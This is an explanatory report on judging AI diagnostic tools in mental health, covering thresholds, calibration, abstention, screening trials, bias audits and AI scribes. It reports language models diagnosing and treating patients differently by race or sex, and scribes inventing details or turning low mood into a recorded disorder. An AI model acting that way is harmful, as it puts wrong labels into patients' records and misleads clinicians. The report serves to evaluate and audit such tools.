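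EarliPoint, the eye-tracking aid to autism diagnosis, is a real example of a tool moving to a new setting. The FDA had previously cleared it only for specialised developmental disability centres. In March 2025 it extended the clearance to qualified clinicians generally, who can use the tool with any child in the age range whose parent, caregiver or health professional has a concern. The company supplied no new clinical data, and the clearance summary describes the change as a clarification.

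In the study behind both of EarliPoint's clearances, 47% of the children had autism and 76% of the positive results were correct. A study of a rival device, Canvas Dx, recruited children with a developmental concern, and 29% of them had autism. At that base rate, about 60% of EarliPoint's positive results would be correct. At a base rate of 10%, 29% of its positive results would be correct.

Sensitivity and specificity can also change with the mix of patients. The experts in the EarliPoint study were certain of their diagnosis for 335 of the 475 children. Subtracting those children from the totals leaves 140 harder cases, in which the device identified 40 of the 71 autistic children (56%) and gave a negative result to 47 of the 69 who were not autistic (68%). A paediatric practice may see more ambiguous children than a specialist centre, but it may also see more who are plainly not autistic.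 Only a study in such practices could show which effect is larger.

### Choosing the threshold

Lowering the threshold catches more people who are ill but also labels more people who aren't. The best threshold depends on how much harm a missed case does compared with a false label.

Let p be the probability that a patient has the disorder, C_FP the cost of a false label and C_FN the cost of a missed one. "Cost" here means any harm compared with making the right decision, in whatever units the clinic likes. Labelling the patient is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving the patient unlabelled has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Labelling is at least as good when

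(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose a depression label only leads a nurse to phone the patient, and the clinic judges a missed case four times as bad as an unnecessary call. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. If a bipolar label would go straight into the record and lead to years of medication, and the clinic judges a false label three times as bad as a missed case, the threshold is 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%.

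In the practice with a 10% base rate, a patient labelled by the example tool has a 31% chance of being ill. That is high enough to justify the phone call but far too low for the entry in the record. Adding up the harm from errors gives the same answer. For the phone call, if a false label does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 4, using the tool does 180 + 80 = 260 units of harm per 1,000 patients, while labelling nobody does 400. For the entry in the record, if a false label does 3 units and a miss does 1, using the tool does 560 units and labelling nobody does 100.

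These ratios are judgements, and a supplier who sets the threshold has already made one. A threshold of 50% implies that a missed case and a false label are equally bad. A clinic can check whether it agrees by working backwards from how often the labels are right, without exact figures for the harms. If 31% are right, acting on them makes sense only if a missed case is at least 2.25 times as bad as a false label. Most clinicians could say whether they believe that when the action is a phone call, or when it is prescribing lithium.

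### Checking that a score is a probability

A clinic needs a probability to use this rule, but many tools give only a score, which is not the patient's chance of having the disorder. For example, PHQ-9 scores run from 0 to 27, and EarliPoint's index typically runs from −30 to +30, with low scores pointing to autism.

A tool is calibrated if its probabilities match how often patients have the disorder. For example, about 30% of the patients it gives a 30% chance should have it. The AUC can't reveal poor calibration, because it measures only whether the tool ranks ill patients above healthy ones. If a supplier halved every probability, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but a patient with a 30% chance of depression would be given 15% and would not get the nurse's call.

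Calibration can also fail when a tool is used in a new setting. Suppose a tool is well calibrated in a clinic where half the patients have the disorder, and it gives someone an 80% chance of having it, or odds of 4 to 1. In a practice with a base rate of 10%, the odds before testing are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1, so the practice should divide the tool's odds by nine. The corrected odds are 4 to 9, which is a 31% chance. This correction works only if patients with the disorder score about the same in both places, and so do patients without it.

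It's safer to check calibration locally, by comparing the predicted probabilities with independent diagnoses of the clinic's own patients, one band of scores at a time. The sample has to include people with low scores, or it won't reveal the cases the tool missed. Good calibration isn't enough, because a tool that gave every patient a 10% chance in a practice where 10% have the disorder would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help distinguish the patients who have it from those who don't. When an LLM writes "I am 80% confident", that figure is generated text and can't be relied on as a probability until someone has checked it in the same way.

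A check can also go out of date. In April 2025 the FDA approved a plan that lets the maker of Canvas Dx change the device's decision thresholds, retrain its model and add certain inputs without a new submission, if it tests each change as the plan requires. These changes could improve the device, but a clinic needs to know when they happen. US rules for autism diagnosis aids also require the maker to explain how it chose the thresholds, so a buyer can ask to read the explanation.

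### What a missed diagnosis costs

Setting every threshold high would reduce false labels but miss more people who are ill, and undiagnosed illness is common and harmful. The US Preventive Services Task Force's *Screening for Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023) cites an estimate that only half of patients with major depression are identified. Only 35% of US adults with a depressive disorder receive care within a year of its onset.

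Untreated depression can interfere with everyday life, and studies link it to cardiovascular events, worsening of other illnesses and earlier death. Depression during pregnancy increases the risk of premature birth and low birth weight, and after the birth it may interfere with bonding. Among people who died by suicide, 83% had visited primary care in the previous year, but only 24% had any mental health diagnosis in their records in the month before they died. These figures don't show how many deaths a diagnosis would have prevented, and the panel found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening for suicide risk.

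Treatment trials give a better idea of what an undiagnosed person loses than links between untreated depression and poor health, which may partly reflect other differences between patients. In primary care patients, psychotherapy reduced depression by 0.42 standard deviations more than control conditions did, across 59 studies. The antidepressant fluoxetine reduced symptom severity by 0.23 standard deviations, across 117 studies. These benefits are modest on average but worthwhile, and people who are never diagnosed will often miss both.

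The FDA warns that a missed autism diagnosis can lead to unsuitable treatment as well as delay. The harm from a missed diagnosis also depends on what care is available. Finding depression early helps little if the wait for therapy is a year.

### When the software gives no answer

Software can avoid some errors by abstaining. Canvas Dx, which the FDA first authorised in 2021 as the Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid, turns its inputs into a number from 1 to 6 and compares it with two thresholds. A number above the upper threshold gives a positive result, and one below the lower threshold gives a negative. Otherwise the result is "indeterminate", which the original version called "no result".

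Innolitics' *Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid*, a copy of the FDA's decision summary, describes the main study. Specialists at 14 US sites assessed children aged 18 months to 5 years without seeing the device's output. One or two other specialists then reviewed each diagnosis using a video of the assessment. Of the 711 children enrolled, 126 did not complete the device's inputs and another 160 did not complete the specialist assessment, leaving 425.

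| Device's result | Children with autism | Children without autism | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 | 78 |
| Negative | 1 | 56 | 57 |
| No result | 58 | 232 | 290 |
| Total | 122 | 303 | 425 |

The device gave no result for 290 children, or 68%. Its reported sensitivity of 98.4% is 63 out of 64, which leaves out the 58 autistic children who got no result. It identified 52% of all 122 autistic children. When the FDA announced the authorisation, it reported an accurate determination in 98.4% of patients with autism, which is true only of those who got a positive or negative result. The false positive rate also depends on whether children without a result are counted, since the 15 false positives are 21% of the non-autistic children who got a result and 5% of all the non-autistic children.

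The device may still be useful, because only one of its 57 negative results was wrong, so a negative could reasonably spare some families a long wait. But if a practice used it on 100 similar children, about 68 would get no result and would still need a full assessment. They shouldn't be treated as probably not autistic, because one in five of the children with no result in the study had autism. The study also excluded children with epilepsy, deafness, known genetic conditions and several other problems, and according to the summary, results for such children may be unreliable.

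The cost rule extends to abstention. If a full assessment costs C_A and gets the diagnosis right, the software should abstain whenever C_A is less than the expected cost of either answer. Suppose a false label and a miss each cost 10 and an assessment costs 2. The software should abstain when the probability of the disorder is between 20% and 80%. If the specialist's waiting list grows and the cost of an assessment rises to 4, the band shrinks to between 40% and 60%. A supplier who fixes the band for every clinic can't account for such changes.

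EarliPoint's 2026 version returns "borderline" for scores just on the non-autistic side of the cutoff. In two studies of children aged 16 months to 7 years, 136 of 812 scored in this range. According to Innolitics, sensitivity was 69.0% when the researchers counted borderline results as negative and 80.2% when they left them out. The device gave a positive result to the same 272 autistic children in both calculations. Both calculations exclude 252 children whose diagnosis the experts weren't sure about.

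The FDA summary includes likelihood ratios, which are a better guide to what each result means. A likelihood ratio is how many times more common a result is among people with the disorder than among people without it. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. EarliPoint's ratios are 4.58 for a positive result, 0.72 for borderline and 0.26 for negative, which work out as follows:

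| Chance of autism before the test | After a positive | After a borderline | After a negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 7% | 3% |
| 30% | 66% | 24% | 10% |
| 50% | 82% | 42% | 21% |

A borderline result barely changes the probability that a child has autism. At a specialist centre where half the children have autism, a child with a negative result still has about a one in five chance of having it. A negative result is also less reassuring for older children than the summary suggests. The summary gives the likelihood ratio for a negative result in this group as 0.18, the same as for toddlers, but its counts give 0.33.

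### Correct labels that don't help the patient

Even a tool that applies the DSM criteria perfectly can overdiagnose. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients meet the criteria for major depression, and 30 of those 100 would recover within weeks without treatment and gain nothing from the diagnosis. The tool labels all 100 and no one else, so its sensitivity, specificity and PPV are all 100%, but 30 of its labels are overdiagnoses.

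Changing the threshold is not a reliable fix, because the tool estimates whether someone meets the criteria, not whether a diagnosis would help. On the day of the assessment, someone who will recover within weeks may have the same symptoms as someone at the start of a year-long depression. Repeating the assessment a few weeks later would tell some of these patients apart.

### Why the US and Canada disagree about depression screening

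Two national panels have drawn opposite conclusions from trials testing whether screening people for depression by questionnaire improves their health. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends screening all adults. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care's *Recommendations on screening adults for depression with a screening tool* (2025) advises strongly against screening all adults with a questionnaire and a cutoff.

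The US and Canadian panels largely agree about accuracy. The US panel cites pooled studies in which the PHQ-9, at the usual cutoff of 10, had a sensitivity and specificity of 85%. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care (2025) assumes that 11% of patients have depression and calculates that screening 100 people would produce 9 true positives, 13 false positives and 2 missed cases. Only 41% of the positive results would be correct (the positive predictive value, or PPV), which is why both panels want a clinician to make the diagnosis.

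The US panel counted 17 trials with 18,437 participants. Eight trials reported whether participants had depression or significant symptoms about six months later, and the odds of this were 40% lower with screening. Among participants who started with high symptom scores, screening raised the odds of recovery by 58%. But the average change in symptom severity did not differ clearly between the groups. The panel also gave weight to the good evidence that treatment works, and it found no sign that screening itself made people worse. It acknowledged some risk from treatment, since suicide attempts occurred in 0.7% of adults taking newer antidepressants and 0.3% of those taking a placebo.

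Most of those screening programmes, though, included extra help, such as care managers who followed patients up. If screened patients also get a care manager, the trial can't show whether the screening or the care manager helped them. Only four of the trials had an unscreened control group.

The Canadian panel therefore accepted only trials in which both groups had the same care available, and it found three. The participants were US patients who had recently had an acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or similar emergency), UK patients seeing a doctor about osteoarthritis, and mothers in Hong Kong two months after giving birth. In the heart trial, screening probably made little or no difference to depression or quality of life. The evidence from the other two was very uncertain.

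None of the three measured overdiagnosis, so the panel could only infer that some would occur. The panel uses the word more loosely than this report does, including people who score above the cutoff without any distress or impairment. These people don't meet the DSM criteria, so a depression label would simply be wrong.

The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care made a strong recommendation against screening, on evidence it rated as very low in certainty, because it advises against a new service when the service would certainly use important resources and nobody has shown a benefit. The US panel doesn't consider the cost of providing a service. The Canadian panel also worried that screening healthy people would take clinicians' time from patients already known to need care. One reviewer of its draft disputed the size of this burden, objecting that the vast majority of people who screen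 positive would never be sent for a further psychiatric assessment.

The two panels largely addressed different questions. The US evidence supports screening combined with organised follow-up, while the Canadian panel asked what the questionnaire adds by itself. The Canadian question is more relevant to a clinic that plans to buy screening software and change nothing else. But three trials in such specific groups are weak evidence that screening doesn't help adults in general. The Canadian advice also doesn't apply to people with symptoms or a history of depression, so it isn't a reason to avoid using a questionnaire with someone who asks for therapy.

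The German DISCOVER trial came closer to automated labelling. According to *Automated Feedback After Internet-Based Depression Screening*, 4,878 people completed an online screening. The researchers randomised the 1,178 who scored at least 10 on the PHQ-9 and had not been diagnosed with or treated for depression in the past year into three groups. One group got no feedback. The other two automatically received their result, advice to see a doctor or mental health professional, and information about depression. One of these two groups got a version tailored to their symptoms and treatment preferences.

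*Do illness beliefs predict uptake of depression treatment after web-based depression screening* reports that six months later, the feedback had neither reduced the severity of people's depression nor led to sufficient care. These people had substantial symptoms and no recent treatment, which made them the group that screening is meant to help. A clinic that wants better results from its software will probably need to pay for someone to contact the people it flags and get them into treatment.

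## Checking whether errors fall more heavily on some patients

A tool can be accurate overall and still make most of its mistakes in one group of patients. Comparing its accuracy between groups won't always reveal this, because accuracy is measured against clinicians' diagnoses, which may be biased in the same way as the tool.

### How biased diagnoses get into the software

In the United States, clinicians diagnose schizophrenia about 2.4 times as often in Black people as in White people, according to a meta-analysis summarised in *The weaponization of medicine*. They may also diagnose bipolar disorder too rarely in Black patients. *Racial differences in the major clinical symptom domains of bipolar disorder* notes that population surveys find few significant racial differences in how common the disorder is, though the surveys include few cases. The paper suggests that clinicians may attribute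 Black patients' bipolar symptoms to schizophrenia or major depression. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites records from an outpatient clinic where African American patients diagnosed with schizophrenia were more likely than White patients with the same diagnosis to screen positive for fairly severe depression.

In the meta-analysis, the gap was not significantly smaller in the 14 studies that used structured interviews or symptom checklists, although a small improvement could have gone undetected. The interviews may carry some of the same bias as clinicians' diagnoses, or rates of illness may really differ, perhaps because of poverty and discrimination. Some Black patients with mood disorders are clearly getting the wrong diagnosis, but nobody knows how much of the gap this explains.

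Suppose a health system has 1,000 Black and 1,000 White patients, and 100 in each group have schizophrenia. Its clinicians recognise all 200, but they also diagnose schizophrenia in 60 Black patients and 10 White patients who really have mood disorders. A developer then trains a model that reproduces these diagnoses perfectly. Its sensitivity and specificity, measured against the records, are 100% in both groups, but 38% of its schizophrenia labels for Black patients are wrong, compared with 9% for White patients. Testing the model on more records from the same clinicians would not reveal the problem.

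Deleting race from the records doesn't solve this, because neighbourhood, hospital, past prescriptions and the wording of notes can all stand in for it. *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry* (2025) used an LLM to measure the proportion of negative sentences in the notes of 29,005 emergency patients. Patients whose notes had a higher proportion were more likely to be diagnosed with schizophrenia, and accounting for this weakened the link between race and diagnosis. The researchers treat negative wording as a sign of clinician bias, but any clinician may write a more negative note about a frightened, agitated patient.

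The wording of a note can also affect a model that was never trained on the clinic's records. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) found that all nine LLMs it tested recommended less intensive treatment when a note contained stigmatising language. A prejudiced colleague's notes can influence a model even if it is not given the patient's race.

### Changing only the description of the patient

Researchers can test for some kinds of bias without knowing the right diagnosis. They copy a case, change only the patient's stated race or sex, and see whether the model's answer changes.

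McCalla and colleagues did this with an eating problem. They wrote a clear case of anorexia and an ambiguous version, each in three styles, and attached 192 combinations of sex, race, age, income, fluency in English and urban or non-urban home. Ten models gave a single diagnosis for each of the 1,152 vignettes. In the clear cases, they almost always answered anorexia, whoever the patient was. The ambiguous cases were very different:

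| Patient described as | Labelled with anorexia | Labelled with major depression |
|---|---|---|
| White | 25.4% | 24.8% |
| Black | 15.6% | 62% |
| Latine | 7.4% | 71% |
| Female | 17.5% | 37.4% |
| Male | 29.8% | 49.1% |
| Low income | 20.1% | 46.1% |
| High income | 27.2% | 40.4% |

Asian patients got the anorexia label most often, in 46.4% of ambiguous cases. The paper also reports that Black patients were "over 6 times more likely" than White patients to be labelled with depression, but that figure is an odds ratio. The share of Black patients given the label was 2.5 times the share of White patients, which is still a very large difference for identical symptoms.

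These results show that the models were inconsistent, but not which group got the wrong diagnosis. In the ambiguous vignette that the paper prints, the patient has a poor appetite, flat mood and social withdrawal after a stressful event, and denies any preoccupation with food or weight, so depression seems a more reasonable answer than anorexia. Clinicians tend to overlook both conditions in men, but the models gave both labels to men more often than to women, so they didn't simply copy clinicians' known habits.

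None of the ten models labelled any White woman with depression in 720 answers, which looks odd because one of them gave that label in 62% of all ambiguous cases. This could be a real effect, but someone should check the published vignettes for an unintended difference. The models are also old. They included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, and all the OpenAI and Anthropic versions have since been superseded.

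Other experiments found little or no bias in diagnosis. *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025) gave ten psychiatric cases to versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and a medical model based on Llama 3, all now superseded. Each case left out the patient's race, implied it or stated that the patient was African American. Two psychologists rated the 120 answers and found minimal bias in the diagnoses, but the models often proposed worse treatment when race was stated or implied. Ten cases are too few to rule out a moderate difference in diagnosis.

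*Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making* varied the patient's trauma history instead. When asked to choose between diagnoses, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were right every time. Llama chose PTSD in 37.5% of the obsessive-compulsive disorder cases, and made this mistake only when the patient had experienced sexual trauma. Outside psychiatry, *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* found no significant racial differences in GPT-5's accuracy on text-only cases, and small differences in Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

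Bias can also affect who gets assessed. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases, presenting each with 32 different patient descriptions and once with none. For several LGBTQIA+ descriptions, GPT-5 recommended a mental health assessment in every case, while the older GPT-4o did so in 41–73% of cases for comparable groups. Some extra attention might be justified, since depression is more common among LGBTQIA+ people, but a rate of 100% means that the details of the case made no difference. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* found a milder bias in patients with bowel complaints. Across ten models, the odds of recommending a mental health assessment were about 50% higher for low-income and unemployed patients. If a service assesses one group twice as often, that group will get about twice as many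 false labels, even if the diagnostic tool is equally accurate for everyone.

GPT-5 is no longer the latest model, but it did no better than the older GPT-4o in this test, so a clinic shouldn't assume that a newer model is less biased.

LLMs also react to trivial changes in wording, so a changed answer isn't always a sign of bias. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they only paraphrased a sentence, it changed 14.1%. They then reanalysed an earlier study that had reported sensitivity to gender and writing style, and only 5 of 120 comparisons remained significant. The method can detect real bias, as it did for gender when models guessed people's occupations from biographies.

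McCalla and colleagues had no paraphrase control, but their main result is hard to explain as random variation. Random changes would go in both directions, whereas all ten models assigned the depression label to Black patients more often than to White patients. Their use of only one clinical scenario is a greater weakness.

### Differences in real interviews and records

Changing a word in a vignette doesn't show how a tool performs on real people. Zhu and colleagues tested five models on 555 interviews against SCID diagnoses, and all five were more accurate about depression in men than in women. The gap was largest for Llama 3 (89% for men and 72% for women) and smaller for GPT-4.1 Mini (91% and 82%). A national survey reproduced in Keough's *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) found depression in 10.4% of women and 5.5% of men. If the men in the interviews were also less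 often depressed, that could explain part of the gap, because a model that usually answers "no" would look more accurate for them.

Differences in accuracy by race varied between models. GPT-5 Mini was right about anxiety for 69% of White participants and 56% of the others, while GPT-4.1 Mini was right for 71% of each group. Only about 120 participants weren't White, and the researchers pooled them into one group, so the study can't show how accurate the models were for Black participants.

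How an automated rater is set up can create or reverse a difference between groups. In Lin's test of 880 versions of a depression rater, women's own questionnaire scores were slightly higher than men's, but the difference could have been due to chance. Sixteen per cent of the versions rated men higher instead, and 14% produced a statistically significant difference that the questionnaires didn't show.

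Few developers have looked for such problems. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction*, a review by Bleuze, Fort and colleagues published in August 2026, covers 201 studies from 2019 to 2024. Only 11 reported the race, ethnicity or cultural background of the people in their data, 5 discussed fairness between groups, and 17 specified that trained clinicians had supplied the labels. The review found no sign that any of the systems had reached routine care, and most of the studies used BERT and similar models, which are much older than today's chatbots.

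### Language, dialect and culture

In the review, 76% of the studies used English, though about half of those didn't state the language. McCalla and colleagues found that describing a patient as having limited English raised the odds of a depression label by 22%, but they changed only that description. A tool that processes patients' speech has to handle the way they actually talk, and none of the experiments above compared the same symptoms described in different dialects.

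Lin's results suggest checking for errors among patients who say little and patients with certain accents. The versions tended to flag talkative participants more often than their questionnaire scores predicted, so the software might miss depression in someone who says little because they are using a second language. Replacing human transcripts with automatic ones changed 5% of decisions for a typical version and 37% for the most affected one. If a service's transcription software is less accurate for certain accents, the service could therefore make more diagnostic errors for patients with those accents.

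Clinicians can also misread cultural differences. *Mental disorders in the Black population* found that 7.1% of the sources it reviewed described difficulty interpreting culturally specific distress, including mood symptoms in Black men that clinicians had classified as severe psychosis. The review did not assess the quality of those sources.

### Why no single measure of fairness is enough

Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in two groups, but the disorder is four times as common in one of them:

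| Per 1,000 patients | Group A (base rate 20%) | Group B (base rate 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 160 | 40 |
| False labels | 80 | 95 |
| Missed diagnoses | 40 | 10 |
| PPV | 67% | 30% |

The tool has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups, but the label is correct for two in three labelled patients in group A and fewer than one in three in group B.

The clinic could raise the threshold for group B until its PPV is also 67%, for example with 30 correct labels and 15 false ones. The tool would then miss 20 of the 50 ill people in group B (40%), compared with 20% in group A. Better tuning can't remove this conflict. If sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups, so is the likelihood ratio of a positive result, and the PPVs must differ whenever the base rates do, unless the tool makes no false labels. Labelling an equal share of each group wouldn't solve the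 problem either, because the tool would miss more ill people in group A or label more healthy people in group B.

The clinic has to decide which inequality does more harm. If a label leads only to a phone call, equal sensitivity probably matters most, because the main danger is missing someone. If the label goes straight into the record, a low PPV in one group is harder to defend. The clinic should also check where the base rates came from. If group A's 20% comes from biased diagnoses, some of the labels shown as correct in the table are wrong.

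### Carrying out an audit

The clinic should choose the groups before seeing any results. Race, sex, age and first language are a reasonable minimum, with gender identity and housing status added where there are enough patients. Pooling everyone who isn't White can hide errors in opposite directions. In McCalla and colleagues' ambiguous cases, Black and Latine patients got the depression label more often than White patients, while Asian patients got it less often. The clinic should also check combinations of groups, such as race and sex. Men got the anorexia label more often than women in every racial group except Latine patients, where 1% of men and 13.8% of women got it.

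Comparing groups takes more patients than most clinics expect:

- To estimate a sensitivity of about 80% to within 10 percentage points, the audit needs about 62 people with the disorder in each group. At a base rate of 10%, that means interviewing about 620 people per group.
- To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between sensitivities of 80% and 70%, it needs about 290 people with the disorder in each group, or 2,900 interviews per group at the same base rate.
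- Estimating PPV is much cheaper, because only labelled patients need an interview. About 100 in each group will give the PPV to within 10 points.

In Lin's study, data from 40 local patients were enough to improve the cutoff, but comparing errors between groups of patients would take far more. Even for the whole sample, the estimate of how common depression was had a margin of about 13 percentage points either way. A small clinic should pool its data with others or require the supplier to do the audit. It shouldn't fill the gaps with simulated patients. When Keough had four LLMs answer a depression questionnaire as members of different groups, every group with a national benchmark scored too high. Two LLMs also shrank the real difference between Black and White adults, and the other two flattened or reversed it.

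The reference standard should be interviews by trained clinicians rather than past diagnosis codes. The clinicians should interview random samples of labelled and unlabelled patients without seeing the software's output or any earlier diagnosis.

Even a structured interview may be biased. Chasson, Williams and colleagues (2017), in *Missed diagnoses in African Americans with obsessive-compulsive disorder*, raised this concern about the SCID itself. No interview is perfect, but a clinic can take several precautions:

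- Have two clinicians assess some patients in every group independently, and report their agreement for each group.
- Ask a second panel to diagnose from transcripts with names and race removed. Speech may still reveal a patient's background, but a large change in the diagnoses would be a warning.
- Whenever the reference diagnosis is schizophrenia, check that the interviewer asked fully about depression and mania.
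- Reassess uncertain cases after six to twelve months, when a mood disorder may be easier to distinguish.
- Recalculate the results on the assumption that some reference diagnoses are wrong. If 40 of 50 schizophrenia labels match the reference, the PPV is 80%. If a fifth of those 40 patients really have a mood disorder, it falls to 64%.

The clinic can also run the swap test on its own anonymised notes without a reference standard. It should concentrate on ambiguous cases, since clear ones may not reveal bias. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, uses three changes that the clinic could copy: changing only the gender, changing only the name to another from the same group, and removing both. It leaves out cases such as pregnancy, where the swap would make no clinical sense. The clinic should also paraphrase the notes and run unchanged notes several times, as *Do Large Language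 Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) does, to see how much the answers vary without a swap. A tool that passes the test could still be biased, because changing "Black" to "White" doesn't alter the rest of a biased note.

For each group, the results should include sensitivity, specificity, positive predictive value, calibration and the share of patients who got no answer. Abstention can hide a problem. When Lin let the software answer only if 80% of the versions agreed, it answered for 82 of 104 people below the depression cutoff but only 24 of 45 above it.

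Before the audit starts, the clinic should decide how large a gap in error rates between groups it will accept and what it will do if the gap is larger. It could stop the software from recording labels for the affected group and use a full assessment instead, provided those patients don't wait longer than everyone else as a result. Setting a separate threshold for each group might reduce the gap, but anti-discrimination law may restrict this. If the training labels are at fault, the supplier needs to retrain the model on better diagnoses, because changing the threshold won't improve its ability to distinguish bipolar disorder from schizophrenia.

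## Controlling what enters the medical record

Before a clinic turns on software that proposes diagnoses, it has to decide where in the patient's record those diagnoses can go and who must approve them. There are four main places:

| Place | What it contains | Who mainly reads it | How software writes to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note text | The clinician's account of the visit | Clinicians and, through online portals, the patient | An ambient scribe drafts it |
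| Encounter diagnosis | Codes for the conditions dealt with at that visit | Billing staff, managers and researchers | The scribe or the record system suggests codes |
| Problem list | The patient's continuing conditions | Clinicians who open the record later | Software suggests additions, or makes them itself if the settings allow |
| Billing claim | Codes for diagnoses and services | The insurer | Coding software suggests codes or assigns them itself |

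Only the clinical note has room for doubts and reasons, such as "possible bipolar disorder, ask about spending next time". An insurance claim includes little more than the diagnostic code, so the insurer can't tell a firm diagnosis from a guess.

Software that suggests codes to human coders is already widespread, according to *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). Newer products can assign codes without a human coder. Scribes can also search a patient's old records for possible diagnoses, according to ASPE, a policy office in the US health department. A label can therefore come from something nobody mentioned in the consultation. Searching for diagnoses in this way already takes scribes partway towards a diagnostic role. The FDA's summary of a November 2025 meeting records a warning from Vaile Wright of the American Psychological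 Association that scribes may evolve in that direction.

### How low mood can become depression

Suppose a patient tells her doctor, "I've been really low for about three weeks, since Mum died." She mentions no other symptoms. Her record could turn out in two ways (the codes come from ICD-10-CM, the US version of an earlier edition of the ICD):

| Step | Accurate record | Record that gains a disorder |
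|---|---|---|
| Transcript | "I've been really low for about three weeks, since Mum died" | The same |
| Summary | Low mood for three weeks since her mother's death | Three-week history of depression after bereavement |
| Suggested code | Z63.4 (covers bereavement) and R45.89 (emotional symptoms) | F32.A (depression, unspecified) |
| After sign-off | Bereavement and low mood on the encounter and the claim | Depression on the encounter and the claim, and perhaps on the problem list |

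The transcript is accurate in both cases. The disorder enters the record when the summary replaces "low" with "depression". The two words mean much the same in everyday speech, but a coder who looks up "depression" in the ICD-10-CM index finds a disorder. The patient has described only one of the five symptoms that the DSM requires for a diagnosis, and has said nothing about how she is coping at work or at home.

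AI scribes routinely translate conversation into clinical language, and clinicians often like it. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* (Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026), a psychiatrist praised a scribe for turning the question "could you hear any voices" into "denied auditory hallucinations". This rewording adds no diagnosis, but other changes alter the meaning. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an evaluation in outpatient clinics, one doctor complained that the scribe "jumped to conclusions that were not my own".

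An automated scribe may also record a suggestion that the doctor has withdrawn. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes on a consultation in which the clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace. Two recorded the thumb splint as applied. This was a single consultation, but a doctor who says "it could be depression, no, I think this is grief" could get a note that records depression.

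If the doctor doesn't notice the change before signing, the record will show depression as her own diagnosis.

### How often scribes get notes wrong

Fox and colleagues ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through the three scribes, which produced 565 notes. One LLM searched the notes for errors, and a panel of LLMs then tried to reject each one. At least one error remained in 31.3% of the notes. The scribes had no patient records, so they sometimes invented names, sexes and dates. Excluding those errors, 24.8% of the notes had at least one error.

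The rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. On a sample of 115 notes, the strict panel found errors in 28%. When the researchers instead asked an LLM whether a reasonable reviewer would want a correction, it found errors in 97%. Two clinicians checked 33 of the errors that the panel had accepted and agreed with 32. They also thought that all 13 of the rejected errors they saw were real, which suggests that the strict figure is too low. (Clinicians who agree with 45 out of 46 flagged errors may, however, simply be inclined to accept what they are shown.)

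Suppliers may quote much lower rates, because some studies count errors per sentence. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation in which 1.47% of the sentences in LLM-written notes contained made-up information, and 44% of those errors were significant enough to affect care. If errors were spread at random, a 20-sentence note would have a 26% chance of containing at least one. A buyer should ask for the error rate per note and the supplier's definition of an error.

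Scribes also leave diagnoses out. In 22 of its 141 consultations, one of the three products omitted a working diagnosis that the clinician had stated aloud. A clinic that checks only for false labels would miss these omissions.

There is less evidence from psychiatry, partly because psychiatrists and therapists have been slower to use scribes. At one US telehealth provider, adoption in therapy and psychiatry levelled off at around 10% two months after launch, according to *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (2025). The most worrying results come from tests by the Canadian province of Ontario. Evaluators played two simulated consultations to scribes from 20 suppliers, and 17 scribes missed key details about the patient's mental health, according to *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*. Some described patients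 as anxious when nothing in the recording supported it, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find*. The auditor general published these results in May 2026, but the tests took place before the province recommended the products to doctors in 2024 (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026). Current versions may do better, and two conversations are too few to estimate an error rate.

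Mental state is particularly hard to record from sound alone. One of the eight psychiatrists in Bokhari and colleagues' study, which used actors as patients, found that the scribe had wrongly described a patient's affect (the emotion the patient shows) as "euphoric". That word could lead a later reader to suspect mania. The scribe also marked topics the psychiatrist hadn't covered as "not done", which is useful because it shows what a diagnosis has left out.

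*AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews* compared AI-written reports with human ones. In one interview, the AI correctly reported that the patient's symptoms had lasted two to three years, but it omitted or fragmented other details, such as the patient having had no earlier psychotherapy or hospital stays. Rewriting a finished note can introduce errors too. *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* found clinical misinterpretations and statements attributed to the wrong person when an LLM put psychiatrists' notes into everyday language for patients.

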